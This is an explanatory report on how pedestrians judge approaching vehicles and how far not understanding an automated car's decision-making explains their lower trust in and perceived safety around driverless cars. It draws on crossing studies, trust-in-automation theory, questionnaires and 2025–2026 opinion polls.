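# Pedestrians' trust and perceived safety around automated vehicles they do not understand

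## What does a pedestrian need to know about an approaching car?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does all the driving, either everywhere or only under set conditions. People usually call it a driverless car if the driving seat is empty or appears to be. Unlike its passengers, pedestrians did not choose the car, have no screen showing what its sensors have registered, and are the ones who get hurt in a collision. *Cognitive Mechanisms of Behaviour Estimation* (Tzigieras, 2025) cites World Health Organization figures of about 1.19 million road deaths a year, 21% of them pedestrians.

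Researchers have studied how pedestrians behave and how safe they feel around automated vehicles for about a decade. A popular explanation of public unease is that nobody outside the car can tell how it makes decisions. Whether that is right depends partly on what pedestrians need to know about any car before they step off the kerb, and on how much of that information human drivers ever gave them.

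SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and only the top two matter here. At Level 4, the software does all the driving within limits, such as a mapped district or a fixed shuttle route. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) quotes the SAE definition, which says the software must handle the driving even if a human ignores its request to take over. Level 5 has no such limits. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts, 2025) describes it as full self-driving in all road conditions without human supervision. A pedestrian cannot tell a vehicle's level from its exterior, and a Level 4 shuttle may well carry an attendant.

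### Crossing in front of a human driver

A pedestrian at the kerb has to judge whether the gap before an approaching car arrives is long enough to cross. Researchers measure this gap as time to arrival, the car's distance divided by its speed. In the studies that Tzigieras reviews, hardly anyone accepts a gap below about 2 seconds and almost everyone accepts one above 6. Decisions vary between 3 and 6 seconds, with roughly half of people crossing at 4 or 5.

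Pedestrians tend to accept less time to cross when a car is going faster, though. Tzigieras cites an experiment by Petzoldt in which the average accepted gap was 3.57 seconds for cars at 30 km/h and 2.98 seconds at 50 km/h. Those gaps are about 30 m and 41 m, so participants wanted more distance in front of the faster car, but not enough to keep the same margin of time. The usual explanation is that, at the same time to arrival, a faster car is further away and its image on the retina grows more slowly, so it looks less urgent than it is. *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019) found the same pattern in real traffic.

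Once a driver brakes, the pedestrian must also judge whether the car is giving way. Drivers who yield typically start braking 3 to 4 seconds before they would reach the pedestrian, and 2.5 seconds before at the latest. Early, gentle braking looks like giving way, while late, hard braking leaves people unsure. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) notes that people also take a slow car close by to be yielding, and that a driver who stops well short encourages them to cross. Treating low speed as a sign of yielding is a rule of thumb that can be wrong, since a car may be moving slowly for other reasons.

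*Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* plots 284 approaches. In 34% of them, the driver slowed enough to lengthen the time to collision before the pedestrian stepped out. The paper suggests that people tend to cross only when a driver gives them more time in this way. The data are weak support for "only", because in the other two thirds of approaches the pedestrian stepped out without that extra time.

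Drivers are more likely to slow for a pedestrian who has right of way. In a study by Lee and colleagues, observers recorded 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six sites in Leeds, Munich and Athens, mostly on roads with a 50 km/h limit. At the one zebra crossing, 73% of vehicles slowed for the pedestrian and 55% stopped. At the five sites where drivers had priority, between 0% and 30% slowed, depending on the site. A zebra crossing is therefore good evidence that a driver will slow, but it doesn't guarantee it.

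Many people believe they depend on eye contact and gestures. In the same 701 encounters, about 4% of drivers made a hand gesture, and fewer than 1% of vehicles honked or flashed their lights. Of the pedestrians questioned afterwards, 27% said they had used eye contact to show that they meant to cross. The observers could not check this because they had dropped eye contact from their list after a pilot, when they could not tell with certainty when it happened.

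AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, tested whether pedestrians can make eye contact with drivers at the distances where they decide whether to cross. Of their online participants, 66% said they try to make eye contact when crossing, and 79% believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen well enough to do so. The participants then looked at photographs of a car taken from 5 to 30 m away in nine kinds of light. At 15 m, 91% of answers about where the driver was looking were "I can't see". At 25 m, 90% of answers about whether there was a driver at all were also "I can't see". After the test, the share who believed pedestrians can see well enough fell to 53%. People at a real kerb may see somewhat better than people looking at still photographs on a home screen, but the gap between what participants believed and what they could see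 is large. The paper offers a plausible explanation for why people don't notice this gap, which is that they look at the windscreen, the car slows, and they assume it slowed because they looked.

Signals between people still have some value. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, describe an American study of recorded traffic in which 60% of encounters involved a two-way exchange. That study counted gaze and movement as well as waving, so its result is consistent with the low counts of honks and hand signals in Europe. The editorial also reports that explicit signals become more frequent as road users get closer to each other. Pedestrians first look at how the car is moving, then look to the driver if they are still unsure.

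### What goes when the driver goes

According to Motamedi and colleagues, pedestrians first use speed, distance and driving style to gauge what a vehicle will do, then look for a glance or a wave from the driver to confirm it. They can still observe how a driverless car moves, but they get no such confirmation unless its makers add an external interface such as lights or text.

Losing the driver's signals matters more in some situations than in others. On a 50 km/h road, pedestrians could barely see the driver of a car 30 m away anyway. In a car park, on a narrow street, or when a car and a pedestrian had each stopped for the other, a nod from the driver used to settle who went first. Lee and colleagues expect explicit signals to matter more at low speeds and in such deadlocks, but their own study sites hardly covered these situations.

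People who encountered automated vehicles in an experiment also considered motion most important. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), participants rated how important various cues had been to their crossing decisions. Yielding behaviour averaged 4.60, speed 4.48, distance 4.28 and time to arrival 3.80, all higher than any explicit cue. The eye-contact research gives reason to be cautious about such recollections, but here they matched participants' behaviour. When participants crossed depended on whether the vehicle yielded, and changes to its exterior made little difference.

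### From sensor to brake

Between a pedestrian appearing at the kerb and a driverless car slowing down, the software goes through roughly five steps:

1. Sensing. Cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, scan the surroundings many times a second.
2. Classifying. The software groups the readings into objects and labels them, for instance as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a parked van.
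3. Predicting. It estimates where each moving object will go next. A pedestrian near a crossing might wait, walk on or step out, so there may be several predicted paths with different probabilities.
4. Planning. It chooses a path and a speed that keep clear of the predicted positions, while also taking account of traffic law, comfort and journey time.
5. Braking. It sends commands to the brakes, motor and steering.

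Some developers train a single network to do several of these steps at once. The vehicle then repeats the cycle. Jayaraman (2021) writes in *Human Behavior Modeling and Human Behavior-aware Control of Automated Vehicles* that automated vehicles typically plan only 1 to 2 seconds ahead and keep replanning because a pedestrian can change course at any moment.

From the kerb, a pedestrian can see only the car's braking. A sensor on the roof doesn't show whether the car has detected her. If the car is 3 seconds away and plans only 2 seconds ahead, its software may not yet have determined whether it will stop for her. Later systems may plan further ahead, and Jayaraman argues for more than 5 seconds. Even then, the plan would be provisional because it depends partly on what the pedestrian does.

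### Three kinds of not knowing

"I don't understand what that car is doing" can mean at least three things.

Intent opacity means that a pedestrian does not know what the vehicle will do. For example, if a car slows from 40 to 25 km/h as it approaches a woman waiting at an unmarked side street, she may not know whether it is giving way to her or about to turn.

Detection opacity means that a pedestrian can't tell whether the vehicle has detected them. Suppose a man steps out from between two parked vans at dusk as a driverless car moves slowly along the row. The car was already moving slowly before he appeared, so he can't tell from its speed whether its sensors have picked him up. Human drivers pose this problem too. Tzigieras cites an analysis of 56 crashes, in which 70% of the pedestrians and cyclists knew the vehicle was coming but misread the situation or misjudged how to avoid it. Some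 had wrongly assumed that the driver had noticed them.

Logic opacity means not knowing how or why the vehicle makes its decisions. In one of Jayaraman's simulations, a car slows for a pedestrian, then begins to accelerate about three seconds later, before the pedestrian has finished crossing the lane. The software had predicted the pedestrian's path and planned around it. A real pedestrian in that lane would have good reason to think the car had detected her, because it slowed. She would then see it speeding up without knowing about the prediction that makes this safe.

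A remedy for one of these can leave the others unaddressed. A lamp that means "stopping" shows the woman at the side street what the car will do, but not whether it is stopping for her or for a red light, or how the software reached the decision. At an ordinary crossing, pedestrians mostly need to know the car's intent and, when it is close, whether it has detected them. They rarely need to know its logic. Few could explain how a human driver decides either, though their long experience of being a person, and often of driving, lets them guess.

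### Deciding before the motion gives the answer

A pedestrian has little time to tell from a car's motion whether it will yield. In an illustrative case, a car travels at 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) and is 36 m from a pedestrian who wants to cross a single lane 3.5 m wide. If the car holds its speed, it reaches her path in about 3.3 seconds, well inside the contested range. If it brakes steadily at 1.7 m/s² from the start, it needs 11² ÷ (2 × 1.7) ≈ 35.6 m to stop, stopping about 40 cm short of her path.

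| Time elapsed | Distance left, constant speed | Distance left, braking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 36.0 m | 36.0 m | 0 m |
| 1 s | 25.0 m | 25.85 m | 0.85 m |
| 2 s | 14.0 m | 17.4 m | 3.4 m |
| 3 s | 3.0 m | 10.65 m | 7.65 m |

A pedestrian walking at 1.2 m/s needs 2.9 seconds to cross the lane. She must start within about 0.36 seconds to clear it before a car that does not brake arrives. By then, a braking car would be only about 11 cm behind where it would have been at constant speed. After a full second, the difference is still only 0.85 m, and it is too late to cross ahead of a car that keeps its speed. She can start early without knowing whether the car is braking, or wait until the braking is obvious. Waiting for the car to stop completely takes about 6.5 seconds.

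How long the pedestrian can watch the car before crossing depends a good deal on her walking speed. At 1.5 m/s, within the range Tzigieras gives for younger adults, she has nearly a second. At 1.0 m/s, near the bottom of the range for older people, she cannot clear the lane in time unless the car brakes. The calculation leaves out reaction time and any margin for comfort, both of which reduce the time available.

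In principle, the pedestrian's view of the car contains enough information from the start to tell whether it is braking hard enough to stop in time. At constant speed, the time to arrival, τ, falls by one second every second, so its rate of change is −1. For a car at distance D and speed v, braking at rate a, the rate of change is −1 + aD/v². If that value is −0.5 or higher, the present braking is enough to stop in time. In the example it starts at −1 + (1.7 × 36)/121, or about −0.49, so the braking is just sufficient. But the pedestrian has to judge this from the car's image, which grows whether or not the car is braking. After one second, a car 1.8 m wide fills about 4.1 degrees of her view at constant speed and 4.0 degrees if it has been braking.

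Actual crossings show something like this split. Tzigieras describes several studies in which pedestrians' decisions to cross in front of yielding vehicles fall into two clusters. Some people cross early, while the gap is still long enough to cross in, whatever the car does. The rest wait until the car has stopped or is clearly about to.

Tzigieras also tested how early people can tell whether a car is stopping, in a laboratory at Leeds that projects a street onto the walls and floor. Participants watched a car with empty seats approach until the scene cut out, then said whether it had been stopping and how sure they were. In one of the 18 approaches, which is close to the example, the car started 33 m away at 40 km/h and braked at 1.98 m/s². At the first cut, at least one second into the approach, participants' belief that a constant-speed car was stopping averaged around 50%. When the car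 had braked from the start, they already leaned towards believing it was stopping. People therefore pick up braking fairly early, though these averages combine three speeds and two starting times to arrival, and participants could concentrate on the question without having to walk.

The braking signal did not fully explain participants' judgements. A model that used only the rate of change of τ gave the same prediction for all six constant-speed approaches, but participants were more likely to think a car was stopping when it was slower or would take longer to arrive. The fit became nearly perfect once Tzigieras added an expectation that the driver or automated vehicle would do whatever was best for it. Early in an approach, when the car's motion gives the least information, people seem to rely on an assumption about how the driver or automated vehicle will behave.

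## Why might not understanding a machine lower trust in it?

Before a car's motion shows whether it will stop, a pedestrian has to rely on an expectation of how it will behave. Psychologists and engineers have studied such expectations since the 1980s, mostly in people who operate machines, such as pilots, ships' crews and factory staff. Their theories provide the best case for the popular claim that people distrust driverless cars because they can't understand them, as well as a good part of the case against it.

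### Performance, process and purpose

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that someone or something will help her reach her goals when she is vulnerable and can't be sure of the outcome. Other researchers define it as a willingness to be vulnerable. For a pedestrian, both definitions mean roughly that she is willing to rely on the car to act safely when she could be hurt if it doesn't.

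Trusting a machine is different from acting on that trust. In Lee and See's scheme, beliefs about a machine shape trust and trust shapes intentions, but time, effort and circumstances also affect what a person does. A pedestrian may trust an approaching car and still wait because she is carrying a child. Researchers have often inferred trust from how willingly or quickly people cross, and *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* objects that trust is an attitude related to these actions but different from them.

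Lee and See divide the grounds for trust in a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including how reliable and predictable it has been. Process is how it works, particularly whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people use it as intended. For a driverless car at a crossing, performance is its record of stopping for people, process is the chain of steps from sensor to brake, and purpose is to carry passengers without hurting anyone.

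The popular claim that people trust a machine less when they don't understand it is based on process, or how the machine works. According to Lee and See, operators tend to trust a machine when they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem able to do what the operators want. A pedestrian who can't see how the car makes decisions lacks this reason to trust it, so she would trust it less if trust were simply the sum of such reasons.

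People infer one ground for trust from another, so the grounds don't simply add up. A woman who has watched forty driverless cars stop at the same zebra crossing will assume that something in them watches for pedestrians. Her neighbour may reason that no manufacturer wants its cars to kill anyone, so they must brake early. Both now have a belief about process without knowing anything about the software.

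Understanding can also lower trust, because algorithms have to seem capable as well as comprehensible for people to trust them. A pedestrian who learns that a driverless car relies on an estimate of where she will walk next may well trust it less.

Lee and See's account more clearly predicts that trust will be fragile when people know nothing of the process. They cite research in which trust was volatile when it had only one basis, and was more stable when based on understanding an agent's motives than when based only on its reliability. Suppose a driverless car creeps forward while someone is crossing. A person who knew that reflections on wet tarmac had caused a sensor error could limit her doubts to wet nights, but someone who didn't know the cause would have no reason to limit them.

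### When lower trust is a good thing

Whether lower trust is a problem depends on how good the car is. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills had too little trust in automated controllers, so they rejected them and lost much of the benefit.

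Lee and See call any shortfall in trust "distrust". "Undertrust" is a better word, because someone can have too little trust in a good car without expecting it to hit her. *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* (Bonneviot, Coeugnet and Brangier, 2023) also treats distrust as a negative attitude that is related to trust but different from a low level of it.

Calibration also has to hold across conditions. Suppose a driverless car gives way to 99 of 100 waiting pedestrians by day, but only 90 of 100 on wet nights. A man who always expects 95 undertrusts it by day and overtrusts it on wet nights. In Lee and See's terms, his trust has poor resolution, because a large change in the car's ability makes little or no difference to it. Opacity is harmful here because he can't tell from the kerb how much rain and darkness affect the car. If he learned this, his trust should rise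 by day and fall on wet nights, but its average would hardly change, so an experiment that measured only average trust would miss the improvement.

### Disposition, situation and learning

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in automation*, examined 127 experiments, reported in 101 papers, in which people worked with an automated system to achieve a goal. They sorted the variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation of any kind. Situational trust depends on the setting and on the person's state at the time, such as mood. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system beforehand and learns while dealing with it.

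Pedestrians who do not know how an automated vehicle makes decisions lack one basis for learned trust, but they can rely on other things. At a first encounter, these are mostly the vehicle's reputation, news reports and their own general disposition to trust. Lee and See report that disposition matters most when a situation is ambiguous. Not understanding the vehicle might therefore widen the differences in trust between people more than it lowers their average trust, with enthusiasts trusting a car they know nothing about and sceptics refusing to.

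Hardly any pedestrian knows how a driverless car decides what to do, so this ignorance can't explain why one person trusts the car and another doesn't, or why the same person trusts it more at a traffic light than on an unmarked road. It could still explain why people in general trust driverless cars less than human drivers, if they do.

In *Trust in AV*, Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2018) based their model on uncertainty reduction theory and tested it on pedestrians in virtual reality. Communication researchers developed the theory to explain how strangers get to know each other. It holds that people become more at ease with a stranger as they get better at predicting and explaining the stranger's behaviour. These two abilities usually improve together when the stranger is a person, but a pedestrian who regularly encounters a driverless car may learn to predict it very well without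 ever being able to explain it.

### Lifts, aircraft and other drivers

Not understanding how a machine works, or how a person makes decisions, is not enough to destroy trust. Few people could say how a lift decides which floor to visit next, or what would stop it falling if a cable snapped, but they get in anyway. Airline passengers fly without being able to explain the autopilot, and drivers on a country road pass within a metre or two of strangers whose decisions they could not reconstruct.

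Lee and See's account can explain why people trust lifts and airliners without understanding them. Both have long safety records, obvious purposes and institutions that oversee them. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they know nothing about because of the education and regulation behind the profession. An inspection certificate on a lift wall gives passengers a similar reason for trust. So not understanding a machine should matter little where its safety record is long and its oversight is familiar, and more where both are new. A driverless car new to a city has a short local record, and few residents could name the body that approved it.

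People also understand familiar machines less well than they think. In experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, participants rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing out step by step how some of these worked, they rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it strongest for things with visible mechanisms. Participants overrated themselves much less on facts, procedures and the plots of stories.

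This counts against the claim that people trust ordinary machines because they understand them, but people may still trust them because they feel they do. Pedestrians may feel that they know how drivers think, just as many of AlAdawy and colleagues' participants overrated how well they could see through a windscreen. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel and no visible way of making decisions, so it may not produce that feeling. This is a conjecture, because Rozenblit and Keil did not measure trust. Researchers could test it by asking people to explain, step by step, how a human driver decides to give way, and seeing whether their trust in drivers falls along with their confidence in their understanding.

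### People who did not choose the machine

The comparison with lifts is weaker for pedestrians than for passengers. Someone who gets into a lift has chosen to use it, and it serves her. Lee and See describe the trusted agent as acting on behalf of the person who trusts it. A driverless car acts on behalf of its passengers, and a pedestrian in its path has not chosen to use it.

Pedestrians have less reason to trust a car's purpose if it is designed to put its passengers first. In *Examining pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles based on attributes of trust*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) interviewed 36 people in China after they had encountered automated vehicles in virtual reality. The researchers had expected that loyalty, which some lists include among the traits that make automation trustworthy, might apply. They concluded that it did not fit pedestrians, since designers are more likely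 to make a car loyal to its passengers. If a pedestrian wonders whose safety the car would put first in an emergency, she can't tell from its record at ordinary crossings. This is one of the few questions for which she would need to know something about how the car makes decisions.

A pedestrian also can't disengage the car and take over, as an operator who distrusts an autopilot can. She can only decline to step out. This is usually a minor inconvenience. In the worked example of a car braking from 40 km/h, waiting for a complete stop took about 6.5 seconds, whereas stepping out in front of a car that doesn't stop could kill her. Even someone who thinks the car will almost certainly stop has good reason to wait, so hesitation need not be a sign of distrust. Once she sees that the car has stopped, she also needs much less trust to cross. She can't wait like this if she is already in the road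 when the car appears.

Finally, an operator may have displays, alarms and years of daily use from which to judge a system. A pedestrian has no such displays, and her own experience is a poor basis for judging rare failures. Suppose she has seen 100 driverless cars approach people at crossings, and every one gave way. If the true failure rate were 3%, she would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048. Her 100 encounters rule out failure rates above roughly 3% with 95% confidence, but she can't tell from them whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. For that she has to depend on published records, regulators or the maker's reputation.

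These differences make it harder for pedestrians to trust an automated car than for passengers to trust a lift. Most of the difficulty, however, comes from not knowing whether the car has detected them and what it is about to do, which they could not learn from a full description of its algorithms.

### A trust model for pedestrians

Hoff and Bashir's model describes operators, and Bonneviot and colleagues note that it needs some adjustment for pedestrians. Zhou and colleagues made such an adjustment in a literature review in 2022, which provided the framework for their interviews. They kept the three layers and identified 14 factors that could affect situational and learned trust. Traffic signals, the behaviour of other pedestrians and perceived risk belong to the surroundings, while mood and attention belong to the pedestrian. The other nine concern the vehicle or what people know of it:

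- brand reputation
- existing knowledge of automated vehicles
- the empty driving seat
- driving style
- unfamiliar appearance
- human-like features
- transparency
- mode of communication
- level of automation

In the doctoral thesis *Investigating pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* (2024), Zhou groups the model's factors more simply by whether they concern the pedestrian, the automation or the environment.

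In their virtual-reality scenes, Zhou and colleagues represented transparency with a smiling face, the words "safe to cross" and a voice that spoke the same message. These signals showed the car's intent but not how it reached its decision, although decision logic would seem to be part of transparency. The 20 of 36 participants who linked transparency to trust were talking about being able to predict the car.

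In these interviews, participants' existing knowledge of automated vehicles was mostly about how well the vehicles had performed. Twelve participants connected this knowledge with reliability, for example through news of accidents. Nineteen connected it with competence, which they judged from media reports or their own experience.

Some participants made their own assumptions about how the cars make decisions. Twenty-five linked their trust to whether the car obeys traffic law, and one assumed that automated vehicles "are all programmed to adhere strictly to the rules of the road". Lee and See describe a similar inference, in which people judge how a machine works from what its designers want. Five participants believed that the cars would obey signals in all circumstances, which Zhou and colleagues regard as a risk of overtrust. Not knowing how the cars work had left these people too confident,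 whereas the popular claim predicts that it would lower their trust.

The counts should be read with caution because the interviewers raised each factor in turn and asked participants to describe its effect in terms of trust, distrust or overtrust. The counts therefore measure which factors people could connect with trust when prompted, not which ones they would have thought of at a kerb. Half of the participants had also used driving systems such as Tesla's, which makes them more experienced than most pedestrians.

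### What the questionnaires ask

Trust questionnaires rarely include a question about understanding a car's logic that isn't also about predicting its behaviour. Without such a question, researchers can't tell whether people distrust the car because they don't know its logic.

Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2019), which builds on Lee and See's work, has a subscale called "understanding/predictability". One item asks whether the respondent could understand why things happened, and another asks whether it is hard to tell what the system will do next. A person who can predict a car perfectly but doesn't know why it behaves as it does would get a middling score, and so would an engineer who knows the principles but can't predict what the car will do in traffic. The expert review in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) credits Körber with checking reliability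 and validity, but not with further testing how the items group together. Researchers who use the subscale would do better to report its items separately.

An older questionnaire, by Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor, has a subscale for understandability, but its items are about using a system. One item combines understanding with prediction by having respondents agree that they know what will happen next time because they understand how the system behaves. Respondents can agree with another item without knowing exactly how the system works. Chancey and colleagues later adapted the questionnaire to Lee and See's three grounds, and in data from earlier experiments the answers did separate into performance, process and purpose. Those answers were only weakly related to scores on a widely used scale by Jian and colleagues, which covers trust and distrust but has no item on how a system works.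 Two experiments that both report "trust in automation" can therefore have measured rather different things.

Questionnaires for pedestrians have even less to do with decision logic. In *Development and Validation of a Questionnaire to Assess Pedestrian Receptivity*, Deb, Strawderman and colleagues (2017) gave 482 people in the United States 16 statements on five topics: attitude, social norms, trust, compatibility with existing traffic, and system effectiveness. One reads "I would feel safe to cross roads in front of" fully autonomous vehicles, and another is about feeling comfortable when loved ones do so. Principal component analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer alike, produced groups for safety, interaction and compatibility, but none for trust. Two teams in France have since tried the questionnaire. One recovered the five original topics, and the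 other found three groups that differed from Deb's.

In *Development and validation of the Automated Vehicle Acceptance Questionnaire for Pedestrians (AVAQ-P)*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) intended to include trust. They surveyed 136 people in Germany online, with an average age of about 32, before and after showing them short videos of an automated vehicle. Trust did not remain a separate factor here either. People answered "I would trust the automated vehicle" much as they answered questions about how useful and comfortable such vehicles would be, so the analysis grouped it with expected benefits. A separate group of statements, labelled trust, included intentionally stepping out in front of the vehicle and paying it no attention, which sound more like overtrust. That group was removed at the next stage.

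A factor for detection did remain, with one item on whether respondents expected the vehicle to recognise them correctly and one on whether they expected it to stop when they wanted to cross. Before the videos, these items had the highest averages in the questionnaire, 5.83 and 5.51 out of 7. The factor predicted willingness to share the road with automated vehicles, though less strongly than expected benefits did (standardised effects of 0.19 and 0.29). It combines what this report calls detection and intent. A car can recognise a pedestrian and still drive on because it has priority, but no single score shows whether a respondent expects this.

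The German questionnaire's items on how things work are about technology in general, such as whether respondents try to understand exactly how a technical system works. People who scored higher on this set of items were more willing to share the road with automated vehicles, with an effect of 0.25. This is not evidence that understanding a car raises trust in it, because the items measure interest in technology, and an enthusiast may know nothing about how the car decides. The item closest to a complaint about the car's decisions was about whether respondents feared that it would make decisions they could not change. That item concerns control, and it is not in the final version.

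The model's overall structure is also tentative, because it fitted the answers less closely than Nordhoff and colleagues required on two measures. It scored 0.89 on one, where they had set a minimum of 0.95, and 0.10 on the other, where they had set a maximum of 0.08.

In *Investigating pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles*, Zhou used answers from 436 pedestrians to develop a questionnaire that measures trust before any real encounter with an automated vehicle. *Development of a measurement instrument for pedestrians' initial trust in automated vehicles* (2024) lists the seven constructs that helped predict this trust, none of which is named for understanding how the vehicle makes decisions. They include predictability, familiarity, reliability combined with competence, and whether the vehicle seems to obey the law and care about pedestrians' safety.

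The omission comes from how Zhou and colleagues coded their earlier interviews. Their codebook has a theme called "Predictability (also known as understandability)", which covers both foreseeing the car's behaviour and understanding its intent. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer whose work on trust in control systems they draw on, listed understandability and "explication of intention" as separate attributes in 1989. When researchers merge the two, the statement "I don't understand that car" gets the same code whether the pedestrian can't tell if the car will stop or doesn't know how it decides.

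## How safe do people on foot feel near driverless cars, and what do they say they do not understand?

Academic questionnaires seldom separate understanding a driverless car from predicting what it will do. Opinion polls don't either, but they reach far more people, and a few cover how safe people would feel on foot, though most cover riding. In Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026), 71% of US adults said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable as passengers. This is weak evidence of how pedestrians feel, because someone who would never ride in a driverless taxi may be content to share a street with one.

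### Polls that ask about walking

In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), a September survey of 1,164 US adult citizens, 66% of respondents said they would feel somewhat or very unsafe on foot in a city with driverless cars, compared with 26% in a city without them. At a crosswalk, 68% thought it safer to encounter a car driven by an average person, 9% thought a driverless car safer, and the rest saw no difference or weren't sure. But Waymo's driverless taxis, which run in several US cities, have 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, according to an insurance institute's finding reported in Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026).

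The newest figures are slightly less negative. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) surveyed 1,112 people in May. Of these, 62% would feel unsafe on foot among driverless cars and, again, 26% would feel unsafe without them. At a crosswalk, 61% preferred the human driver and 11% the driverless car. The two polls have margins of error of 3.7 and 3.9 points, so a change between them must exceed about 5.4 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. Only the 7-point fall in preference for the human driver is that large, since the share who would feel unsafe fell by 4 points. Another round of YouGov's *Driverless Cars* put the share who would feel unsafe on foot at 64%.

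In September 2025, 73% of people aged 65 and over said they would feel unsafe walking in a city with driverless cars, compared with 58% of those under 30. For a city without driverless cars, the figures were 22% and 24%, so older people were not more nervous pedestrians in general. Women felt less safe than men in both cases, but the gap was 5 points without driverless cars and 12 points with them.

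Only 12% of respondents in 2025 and 19% in 2026 said that driverless taxis operated in their city or town, so most were predicting how they would feel near a driverless car rather than remembering an actual encounter.

YouGov also asked about drivers and passengers, which makes it possible to check whether driverless cars worry pedestrians in particular. These are the shares who would have felt unsafe in September 2025:

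| Role | With human drivers only | With driverless cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in a city | 26% | 66% | 40 points |
| Driver in a city | 21% | 64% | 43 points |
| Passenger in the car itself | 14% | 64% | 50 points |

In May 2026, the differences were 36, 37 and 49 points. Driverless cars don't unsettle pedestrians more than passengers. They should if people worry mainly about whether the car has detected them or will stop for them, since passengers are not in its path. People in all three roles may dislike depending on a machine whose decisions they can't follow, which would fit the popular claim. They may equally just doubt that the technology works. The comparison is rough because a passenger depends on the car for a whole journey and a pedestrian for a few seconds. Pedestrians also felt less safe to begin with, which left less room for an increase.

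### What polls offer as reasons

In June, 1,053 adult Londoners picked up to three concerns about driverless taxis for the Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026). The most common were the vehicle's ability to respond to unexpected situations (48%), the risk of collisions (41%) and technical failure (39%). The absence of a human driver and the newness of the technology each got 28%, and job losses 25%. Fewer people chose hacking, cost, privacy or congestion.

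Americans surveyed by YouGov in May 2026 gave similar answers, though they were asked about the disadvantages of riding in a driverless taxi. Of these respondents, 59% selected technical malfunctions, 59% job losses, 53% difficulty with unexpected situations and 49% the lack of human assistance.

Neither list includes "I do not understand how it decides", nor does any other published question in these polls, so they can't show how many people would give that reason. The most popular answers concern what Lee and See call performance. But a Londoner may doubt that a taxi could cope with a burst water main because she has no idea how the software works, or because she has read a lot about it. "Absence of a human driver" is just as ambiguous. People who chose it might miss a driver's nod at a junction, worry that nobody would be there to help after a crash, or dislike the idea in general.

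People rarely go outside a list of options, so the fact that only 1% of Londoners chose "other" doesn't show that the list covered nearly everyone's reasons. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Only 8% of those offered five options gave a different answer, but 43% of those offered none gave an answer that wasn't among the five. If a poll added "I do not understand how it decides", many people would probably agree, but this wouldn't show that they would have thought of it themselves.

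*Rise of the Machines* (2026), from the University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center, reports a survey in which 1,280 Los Angeles County residents rated how safe they felt when using various kinds of transport. Only 9% considered driverless taxis safe or very safe from accidents. This was the lowest share for any kind of transport, but the difference from Uber and Lyft rides with a human driver, at 12%, was not statistically significant. The researchers write that they can't tell whether residents distrust Waymo's technology or the way other drivers will react to it, and a fear of other drivers would have nothing to do with how the car makes decisions.

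*Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (Pavlov, 2026) reports a J.D. Power survey in which 58% of Americans correctly defined full automation, up from 43% two years earlier, but their confidence in it did not change. Over a longer period, confidence in the safety of driverless cars has fallen. *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* (James) reports that 58% of Americans told Gallup in October 2025 that roads would be safest if all or most cars had human drivers, up from 47% in 2018.

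If people lacked confidence in driverless cars because they knew too little about them, confidence should have risen as they learned more. It didn't, but this is only weak evidence against the popular explanation, because much else changed in those years, including the number of driverless cars on the road and the amount of news about them. People who can define full automation also may not know how a car decides whether to brake. In London, YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found most people uncomfortable but inclined to believe that such cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. Many of them seem to think the technology is unfinished, which is different from finding it hard to understand.

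### People who meet driverless cars regularly

Interviews can reveal more about what people don't understand, particularly when the people interviewed have encountered the cars. For *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) interviewed 52 people who lived in US cities with automated vehicles and had encountered them in traffic, each for about 45 minutes over Zoom. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker also worked on the AVAQ-P questionnaire in Germany, but the interviews used open questions and the participants had real encounters to describe.

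Participants met automated vehicles while driving and cycling as well as on foot. Of those who stated how often, 26 of 34 met them at least weekly on foot, 27 of 34 while driving, and 14 of 31 while cycling. Nordhoff and colleagues do not break the results down by type of road user, so a complaint about unpredictable cars may come from a driver rather than a pedestrian. Some of the vehicles also had an attendant on board.

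The sample is not typical of city residents either. Nine participants came through an online forum about self-driving cars or its members' contacts, and 37 of the 45 who gave their education had a university degree.

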